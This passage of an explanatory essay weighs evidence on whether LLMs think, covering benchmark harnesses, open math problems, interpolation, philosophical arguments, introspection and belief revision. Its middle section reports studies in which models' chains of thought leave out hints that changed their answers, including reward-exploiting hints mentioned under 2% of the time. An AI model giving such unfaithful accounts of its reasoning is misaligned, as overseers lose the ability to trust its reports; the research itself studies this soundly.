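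The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no knowledge of the games. Chollet drew the same distinction when he responded to Sol's result, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. But when testing whether a machine thinks, it seems fairer to let it remember its own reasoning, as we would a person.

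TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra may be able to work out the games without a long chain of thought, or it may have been trained on so many similar games that little was left to work out.

Some evidence supports the second explanation in the case of Opus 5. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The set's creator, Guanghan Ning, says this is consistent with training on games of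 the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Chollet's standard requires a problem to be new to the developers as well as to the machine, which is hard to guarantee when the format is public.

### Research mathematics

An open problem in mathematics is new in a stronger sense, because nobody has the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous one in a single attempt in May 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving another, the cycle double cover conjecture, and discusses possible reasons the same model did badly at simple games.

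FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI claims that its own model, Astra, scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection. The problems aren't new in the way an open problem is, because somebody already knows the answers.

A correct proof of an open problem may still use existing ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of Astra's most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. If the experts are right, Astra started much closer to the solutions than OpenAI suggested.

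Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) describes First Proof, a project in which a team of mathematicians gave leading LLMs ten research problems that the team had solved but not published. To avoid contamination, they kept their solutions off the internet until afterwards. The models therefore couldn't recall the solutions, though they could have read papers that use the same methods.

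### What counts as new

Most human mathematics combines known methods, so a standard of novelty that excludes combining them would exclude most mathematicians' work. A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked, in the comments on the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, whether AI solutions use new tricks or only techniques that worked on similar problems. Another reader pointed to a paper about AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and judged that the answer was in between but closer to known techniques.

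Saying that a machine "only recombined known techniques" describes its solution, not how it found it. If a proof takes six steps, each using one of 50 standard techniques, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, possible sequences. A machine could try them blindly and use a proof checker to identify one that works, much as the winner of the 2020 ARC competition did with grids. But a machine that succeeds in one attempt must have some way of choosing among the sequences.

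A machine that proves a new theorem might choose its techniques by working out what the problem requires, or by association, because those techniques have tended to go together in similar problems. Experienced mathematicians probably do some of each. A new theorem is therefore excellent evidence against recall and blind search, but weaker evidence against association. The evidence against association is stronger if the proof needs a combination of techniques that the literature gives no reason to expect.

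### Interpolation and extrapolation

Some critics say that LLMs can interpolate, or fill gaps between training examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The difference is clear when the examples vary in only one measurement. If a model is trained on the prices of houses of 50 to 200 square metres, predicting the price of a 120-square-metre house is interpolation, and predicting the price of one of 500 square metres is extrapolation.

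With many measurements, nearly everything becomes extrapolation. Suppose that a model has seen n examples, and that a new one comes from the same source. On any one feature, the new example falls outside the earlier range only if it is the highest or lowest of all n + 1. If there are d features and they vary independently, the chance that it falls inside the range on every one is

((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))ᵈ

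For 1,000 earlier examples, this gives:

| Number of features | Chance of falling inside every range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 500 million |

Strict interpolation is even rarer, because a new example can fall within the range of the earlier examples on each feature and still not lie between those examples. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues for this general point, and adds that hardly anyone could say what the distribution of an LLM's training data is.

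Real features don't vary independently, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation partly survives. If a few underlying features account for most of the variation, a new example may well lie between old ones on those features. But whether it does depends on which features we count. The base 9 version of the kiwi problem may be unlike anything in the training data as a string of characters, yet quite ordinary as a case of adding and carrying. So the claim that "LLMs only interpolate" is false if it refers to the raw text, and otherwise incomplete until somebody specifies the features. A network that represented a problem by its logical structure could interpolate between structures, and that might be a good description of thinking.

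### An inference from behaviour

Four academics have argued that the accumulated evidence is already sufficient. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer yes. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument is easiest to assess as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence:

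1. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve.
2. LLMs now do the same kinds of things, often at the level of experts.
3. We should apply the same standard to both.
4. So we should conclude that LLMs are intelligent too.

On this view, no single test is decisive. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have reached the first two tiers and that few people ever reach the third.

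One objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. As Johnson presents it, the charge implies that LLMs must fail on new problems, so it can be tested, and solving an open problem counts heavily against it. A critic could instead demand a scientific revolution, but Chen and colleagues reject that standard because we don't apply it to individual people. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests a precise version of the charge, that word statistics and surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It uses tasks resembling invented languages, where a model can't simply rely on having seen the words together before.

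Success on new problems counters the objection that LLMs rely on recall and surface statistics. It doesn't counter the view that LLMs form genuine representations but link them by association, because that view doesn't imply that they will fail on every new problem.

Chen and colleagues also disagree with Chollet. They answer the objection that LLMs need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two may be equally good at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, and that the slower one's results are weaker evidence of how he would do at another game.

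*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses the term "strange intelligence" for intelligence that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways. If machines have this kind of intelligence, their results at one task are an especially poor guide to how they will do at others. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example if OpenAI's account of its mathematics is right, because we would expect a person who could settle a longstanding conjecture to manage a simple puzzle game.

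### Knowing how the machine was made

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disputes the third step, arguing that people and LLMs are not two comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, and we have no rival explanation of what people do. But we do know that LLMs work by statistically optimising token prediction, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. On this view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

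But this comes close to the redescription fallacy, because we can know that a network predicts tokens without knowing how it gets a particular answer. No machine could meet Vannacci's standard anyway, because a machine that thought would do so by means of its mechanism, and a full description of the mechanism would account for its behaviour. That wouldn't show that the machine doesn't think, any more than a full description of someone's neurons would show that she doesn't.

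The philosopher Edward Feser denies that there are two hypotheses to compare. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that we know stage magicians only simulate magic because we know what kind of methods they use, and that we know in the same way that AI only simulates intelligence. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a magician chooses the method behind each trick, whereas the developers of an LLM choose an objective and the training finds the method. Feser also argues that algorithms respond only to the form of symbols, not to their meaning. This is Searle's position, so it faces the objections to the Chinese room.

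Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a more modest point that is harder to answer. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says the inference should use everything we know. He can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a shop is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if he learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes. Similarly, it is not prejudice to take into account that engineers built a machine and that it never grew up or went to school.

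In terms of the odds formula, Maudlin is saying that a non-thinking LLM is more likely to pass than a non-thinking person would be, because developers trained it on what thinkers write. The same performance is therefore weaker evidence of thinking in an LLM than in a person. He also claims that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

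His argument is strongest for tasks that people have written about at length, such as small talk and standard exam questions. It is weaker for an open problem, which has no existing answer to imitate. How much weaker depends on how close the training data came to the solution, which outsiders can rarely find out.

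## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence

A reasoning model's chain of thought seems to show how the model got from the question to the answer, regardless of what was in its training data. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through logically connected steps, which people do with thoughts and reasoning models do with text. But the text could relate to the answer in at least three ways.

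A model's written reasoning could be the thinking itself, as when somebody does a long division on paper that she couldn't do in her head. It could also be a record of thinking that happens inside the network, or it could merely accompany an answer that the network reached in some other way. In the kiwi problem, a model might write "44 + 58 = 102, and 102 + 88 = 190". If the network needs the written 102 to get 190, the text is part of the thinking. If the network had already added the numbers internally, the text is a record of that addition. If it had recalled 190 from a website, the text doesn't show how it got the answer.

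Experimenters can test whether a model's chain of thought accurately records how it reached its answer by adding something to the question that changes the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the first method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option (A). The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

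*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether reasoning models' chains of thought include the hints that change their answers. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of their chains mentioned doing so.

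Later measurements vary widely. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with hints that pointed to wrong answers. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. This happened in 10,276 of about 30,000 runs with the five kinds of text hint. According to his main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that the difference could come from his more explicit hints, changes to the model, or a more lenient judge.

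His own results also depend on the judging method. The table compares Claude's verdicts with those from a second method, which searched each chain for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
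| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, probably because the phrase search accepts any chain with words like "the professor said", while Claude had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint. A chain that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached would pass only the phrase search.

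Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. If adding almost any sentence to the prompt can change a model's answer, the new answer will sometimes match the suggested one by coincidence. In those cases, there is no influence for the chain of thought to mention.

Young found a much larger gap between the chain of thought and the final reply. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final replies did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one answer, so a model that replied with only the answer was following instructions.

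Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any description of it in sentences must leave something out. They had three small models answer each question many times and calculated how often at least one chain in a batch would mention the hint. With 16 chains, the figure for Google's gemma-3-4b was nearly 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that many omissions result from selection.

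That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would also have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for two less conspicuous hints (an answer in the metadata and black squares marking an option). But Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't make the rest of the chain false.

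### Changing the steps

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes. With the kiwi problem, an experimenter could change the written 102 to 112 and let the model continue. An answer of 200 would show that the model had used the altered number, but 190 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the text or corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of such changes varied greatly from task to task in the Claude models they tested.

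Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their set-ups this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. Those chains had affected the answer without mentioning the hint. A hint can therefore act partly through what the model writes. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments might then lead it to give that answer.

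In another test, they retrained a model to forget one written step and then had it answer without writing anything. If the answer changed, the step had described something the network relied on even when it wasn't writing. At least half of the chains they could test this way from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B contained such a step. This is evidence that the chain is partly a record of what the network relies on, whereas the dots test checks whether the network uses the chain itself to reach its answer. A model's results can differ between the two tests, as with gemma-3-4b, which did relatively well on the dots test and badly on the forgetting test.

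### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Some of the strongest evidence that written reasoning steps can be useful without meaning anything comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a correct path, and a trace of the A-star search algorithm finding that path.

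A-star keeps a list of cells that it could explore next. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. The trace has a line for each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes exploring. The rules are exact, so a program can check every line, which is practically impossible for a long chain of thought in English.

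The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze, and trained new networks on these mismatched pairs. They used separate networks for mazes without loops and for cave-like mazes with loops. The table shows how many new mazes the networks solved.

| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
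| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on wrong traces never produced a valid one, yet they solved more mazes than the networks trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths widened the gap on mazes without loops, where the networks trained on wrong traces solved 99.5% and the others solved 89.6%. On the cave-like mazes, it raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its traces that were valid fell from 81% to 43%.

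So the traces must have helped for some reason other than their meaning. Networks trained on a mix of right and wrong traces did worse than those trained on all right or all wrong ones, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that traces help when they follow a consistent pattern. Each extra token also gives a network another round of computation, whatever the token is.

This result comes from comparing networks with different training, so it doesn't show that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. One network may use its traces even if another doesn't need them. Kambhampati's group also points out that correct paths often follow invalid traces. In one experiment, 88% of correct paths followed a valid trace for mazes of familiar difficulty, but only 52% did for the hardest mazes. However, small errors add up over a long trace, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Traces for the hardest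 mazes ran to over 4,000 tokens, or roughly 850 lines, so a network that got 99.9% of its lines right would produce a fully valid trace only 43% of the time.

Networks can learn to write accurate records of a search. In *Beyond A\** (2024), an earlier study with the same kind of traces, networks reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without error on more than 90% of the test mazes.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on correct answers did better at answering questions when the accompanying reasoning steps were incorrect than when they were correct. They think chains of thought sound like thinking because the models imitate people who think on paper. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes "aha", but they argue that this doesn't mark a sudden realisation, because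 the network's next computation differs from the last only in having one more token as input.

That argument overlooks the network's internal activity, which led it to choose "aha". That activity might already have registered that an approach was working, though we can't tell from the word whether it had. But readers seem to be swayed by such words anyway. In another of the group's experiments, people who saw a chain or a summary of it were more likely to trust the answer, whether or not it was right.

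### Problems that need the written steps

Written steps clearly help on hard problems. The maze network without traces solved far fewer mazes, reasoning models beat ordinary ones on Apple's medium-difficulty puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

In the ARC games, the content of the text probably matters as well as its length. A player who has found out what a key does needs to remember it, and a few pages about another game could not replace that information. The same is true of the intermediate results of a long calculation.

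Hints therefore make unfaithful reasoning unusually easy. Copying a professor's answer requires no working out, so a network can choose it at once and then write whatever usually accompanies an answer of that kind. It has less freedom to do this when it needs the written steps to reach the answer. But a later model may not need written steps for the same problem. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none".

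Even a step that the network needs may be only one cause of its answer. The strongest evidence from a chain would come from changing a step's meaning and finding that the answer changes to match. In the kiwi problem, the answer would change from 190 to 200. If the network had only learned that some text comes before an answer, there would be no reason for its answer to change in that particular way.

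### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right, and 12% picked the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

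In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their choices from shared ideas about why anyone would make such a choice, rather than observing those causes. That is why outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations.

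These experiments closely resemble the hint test, and they show that an unfaithful account doesn't imply an absence of thought. The shoppers could think, although they were wrong about what had influenced them. An unfaithful account shows only that something it omits helped to produce the answer.

When a leaked answer key influences a model's answer but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it, that influence may or may not have been a thought. The model might infer, without writing it down, that the key gives B, that answer keys are usually right, and that the answer is therefore B. That would be thinking under the working definition. Or the appearance of "B" in the prompt might make "B" a more probable answer, much as "ocean" and "moon" bring the detergent Tide to mind. The hint test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Since thinkers and pattern matchers both give unfaithful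 accounts, the likelihood ratio for an unfaithful account is probably close to 1.

Unfaithfulness weakens the case that a model is thinking when that case rests on how sensible its chain of thought looks. If a model can write convincing reasons for an answer it took from a hint, then convincing reasons are poor evidence of how it reached its other answers. Discovering that a person has misreported her reasons weakens the case that she thinks much less, because we usually have other grounds for believing it.

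### Why a model would say that it thinks

An experimenter could also ask a model whether it is thinking, and what about, but the answer is very weak evidence by itself. The training text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, doubts and sudden ideas, and a network trained to continue such text would produce similar ones whether or not it had any thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compares this material to a playbook for acting like someone who can introspect. Developers may also train chatbots to talk about themselves in a particular way, so a model's denial that it thinks is no better evidence than a claim that it does.

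Even a true report may not come from introspection. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for an LLM, does so because its developers trained it to. A report is more informative if the model couldn't have learned it from human testimony. Lindsey describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features of the options. The model could then report the weights accurately without seeing its own choices, and nobody could have written about those weights beforehand. The shoppers in the stocking experiment were worse at reporting a much simpler influence on their choices.

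Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally good at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no further advantage when a model predicted itself. If so, a model's accurate predictions about itself may come from the same ability it uses to predict similar models, rather than from special access to its own workings.

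### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got round the problem of testimony by planting a known state in a model and seeing whether the model could report it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that stands roughly for bread.
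2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activity while it answers. On others, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge the answers.

Lindsey sets four conditions for a good report. It must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. And the model must have registered the state as its own before describing it, instead of just saying an injected word such as "bread". In practice, an answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly.

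Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the thought was injected at the strength and place in the network that worked best. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one, and neither did any of the other released Claude models Lindsey tested. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a report from Opus 4.1 multiplies the odds that a thought was injected by at least 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or about 7. Naming the right word makes the evidence stronger. A "no" is only weak evidence that nothing was injected, because Opus 4.1 missed most injected thoughts.

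A pattern might have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore planted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. The model might also have favoured any answer that let it talk about bread. Lindsey gave it another way to bring up the word by inviting it to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

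In one failed trial, with a pattern for "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong patterns made it ramble about the planted word or write gibberish. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Models with only pre-training gave many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect planted thoughts, so later training seems to matter.

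Another of Lindsey's experiments involved both introspection and confabulation. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said that it was an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often said that it had meant to say the word and made up an explanation for having thought of it. Adding the pattern afterwards had no similar effect, which suggests that the model was using some trace of its earlier activity to answer. People can be fooled similarly. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

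Lindsey tested only his own company's models and used few different prompts. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses a prompt stating that half the trials are controls, and scores noticing a thought separately from naming it, since one can happen without the other. Lindsey found that random patterns with no particular meaning sometimes made Opus 4.1 report a thought, and he suspects that the model invented the content.

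Concept injection is good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states and aren't just imitations of human testimony, but it is weaker evidence of thinking. Lindsey suggests that the model may simply have a mechanism for detecting unusual activity, and a smoke alarm can signal its own state without thinking. The planted states were also single concepts, and having the concept of bread in mind doesn't require judging anything about bread. An experimenter who could plant a whole judgement, such as that the bread is stale, could check whether the model reports it and whether it then concludes that somebody should buy a new loaf.

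## Whether reasons or only retraining can change its conclusions

If a machine concludes that somebody should buy bread because the loaf is stale, telling it that the loaf is fresh should make it drop the conclusion. An experimenter can therefore test the machine without planting anything in the network, by giving it a reason to abandon a conclusion and seeing whether it does.

Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and then vomit. If you later learn that somebody had poisoned it, you will stop believing that lutefisk made you ill, but the smell may still make you feel sick. Gottlieb and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum to show how association and inference differ. A reason can change the belief, but the nausea will fade only with further experience. You could eat lutefisk many times without falling ill, which psychologists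 call extinction, or repeatedly pair it with something pleasant, which they call counterconditioning.

They turn this into a test. A step from one thought to another is associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it but a reason can't. The word "directly" excludes methods such as brain damage, which could disrupt either kind of step and so can't be used to tell them apart.

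### The argument from rationality

Gottlieb and colleagues developed the test in response to Stoljar and Zhang, who argue that LLMs don't think at all:

1. If LLMs think, they are rational.
2. If LLMs think, they are not rational.
3. So LLMs do not think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. They base the first premise on an extreme case. If none of a person's beliefs ever supported any other, it would be better to say that the person wasn't thinking than that they were thinking terribly. The premise only requires most inferences to be correct, so it allows for the ordinary mistakes that psychologists have documented.

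The second premise depends on what an LLM's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that an LLM would always reason from premises about patterns of words. It would infer "Paris is in France" from "the word 'France' often follows 'Paris is in'", which confuses a word with the thing it names.

This premise is doubtful. What people write is often good evidence about the world, as when someone learns geography from an atlas, although a thinker would also need some reason to trust the writers. The premise also assumes that nothing in the network represents Paris itself, and a training objective based on words doesn't establish that.

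Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a system that predicts the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities when asked about the world, which is another reason to think LLMs irrational. Someone with incoherent probabilities might give rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. They should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.10 to win a dollar whatever the weather. But people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and a thinker can fall short of coherence and still make mostly correct inferences, so Goldstein's result doesn't establish the second premise.

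Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise. To be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, they argue, and an incorrect inference is still an inference. Making inferences is a way of thinking, so anything irrational thinks. They check the crucial step against three accounts of inference:

- Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, you must take your premises to support your conclusion. You can do this wrongly, just as you can see a straight stick as bent and still be seeing it.
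- For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, an inference follows a rule that is built into the mind and responds to the structure of thoughts, which makes it partly a demand on how a machine is designed. The rule can be a bad one, such as concluding that it rained because the street is wet.
- Cameron Buckner treats inference as a judgement that a new situation resembles earlier ones. He describes lions that normally avoid giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but have learned to attack when a giraffe is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a lioness misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked, she has still made an inference.

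This reply shows that irrational thinkers are possible, which Stoljar and Zhang never denied. They could also answer that a system whose steps never make sense isn't making inferences at all, even bad ones. The reply works better for a system whose mistakes form a pattern. A student who always infers from a wet street that it has rained is evidently following a rule, and saying she isn't thinking would leave her answers unexplained.

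### Four ways to change a language model

Gottlieb and colleagues leave open whether LLMs think, but argue that if LLMs do, their thinking is only associative. They apply the test to each way of changing what a model does.

Developers can change a model's outputs by continuing its pre-training. Suppose a toy model is trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous example of grammatical nonsense. Given "sleep", it outputs "furiously". If developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it gradually starts to output "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction, because "sleep" repeatedly appears without "furiously".

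Developers can also fine-tune a model. One that has learned from internet forums might answer users with "that's a stupid question". If people give such replies low ratings, fine-tuning makes them rare. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning, because the low rating works like a punishment. They don't assume that the model feels anything, only that the rating discourages the behaviour.

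Another option is to change a setting such as temperature, which makes improbable words more or less likely. This affects every answer rather than a particular step. It has been compared to using electrodes to make you think of food whenever you do arithmetic, which wouldn't help anyone learn how you did arithmetic before.

The first two classifications show little by themselves. A toy model that has seen one sentence can hardly do anything except associate, but that needn't be true of a model trained on trillions of words. Repeated exposure can also change an inference. Someone who believes that all swans are white will give up the belief after seeing enough black ones, because they are evidence against it, and a teacher's marks can lead a pupil to adopt a better method of reasoning. An LLM's steps would be associative if nothing but retraining could change them, so the argument depends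 on the fourth method, conversation.

### Whether conversation gives a model reasons

If you tell a chatbot that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it will normally stop saying that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, which looks like responding to a reason. A chatbot can also pick up a new rule during a conversation. If you tell it that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, it will say that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

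But Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it is a response to reasons, because the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. A consideration can count in favour of doing something without being the reason someone does it. For example, vegetables are healthy, but you might eat them only to please your parents. They argue that you have to believe something for it to be your own reason. If an LLM has beliefs, its parameters store them, so it can't acquire a belief in a conversation that leaves the parameters unchanged. The remark about Baltimore therefore can't be the model's reason for anything.

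This seems too strict. If you tell a woman who can't form lasting memories that a bridge is closed, she might work out another route and then forget the exchange ten minutes later. She surely reasoned from what you told her, even though she stored no lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. In an LLM, a passing judgement could consist of the network's activity while it processes the conversation, and that activity does change with every message.

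We should also expect fixed parameters if a model is reasoning. When you learn that the lutefisk was poisoned, you apply your existing way of drawing conclusions to a new premise. In an LLM, the parameters could hold the method while the conversation supplies the premises.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding account, in which a reason works by directing attention. LLMs have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each part of the text affects the processing of the others. But Gottlieb and colleagues agree with the philosopher Susanna Siegel that we can call attention rational or irrational only when an inference guides it, as when a prejudiced conclusion leads an employer to notice only the flaws in somebody's CV. So we would need to know whether a model was inferring before we could use its attention as evidence of inference.

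That may be right, but it also weakens their own argument, which depends on the premise that reasons can't change an LLM's steps. If we can't tell whether conversation supplies reasons, we can't tell whether that premise is true, so it can't support the conclusion that LLMs only associate.

### Correcting a premise

The content of a reason determines which conclusions it should affect. We can therefore test whether a machine responds to reasons by checking whether the right conclusions change, without first deciding what counts as a belief.

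Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Nadia was born in Leeds, owns a bakery called Crumb, and is Ruth's daughter. Ruth also has a son, Tomas, who is a dentist. Another woman, Helen, has a son, Omar, who is a pilot. After asking some questions, the user apologises for a mistake and says that Nadia's mother is Helen, not Ruth.

| Question | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Nadia's mother? | Ruth | Helen |
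| Who is Helen's daughter? | Not stated | Nadia |
| Who is Nadia's brother? | Tomas | Omar |
| What does Nadia's brother do? | Dentist | Pilot |
| Who is the mother of Crumb's owner? | Ruth | Helen |
| Is Ruth older than Nadia? | Yes | Not known |
| Who is Tomas's mother? | Ruth | Ruth |
| Where was Nadia born? | Leeds | Leeds |

The first six answers should change and the last two shouldn't. A machine that had only associated Nadia with Tomas would probably keep naming him as her brother. One that replaced "Ruth" with "Helen" everywhere would get the first question right but would also wrongly name Helen as Tomas's mother. The question about age is particularly useful because the old answer loses its support and nothing replaces it. The machine has to notice that it concluded Ruth was older only because she was Nadia's mother.

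This case is invented, but most of its questions follow criteria that Cohen, Biran and colleagues set out in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They collected 5,000 changes to facts, such as giving the singer Prince a new brother. For each change, they checked whether related facts changed as they should (the new brother should have Prince as a sibling) and whether others stayed the same (Prince should keep his mother and his other siblings).

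One study of five models compared editing the parameters that seem to store a fact with putting the new fact in the prompt. The three editing methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it. Putting the fact in the prompt worked best, though it still left plenty of room for improvement.

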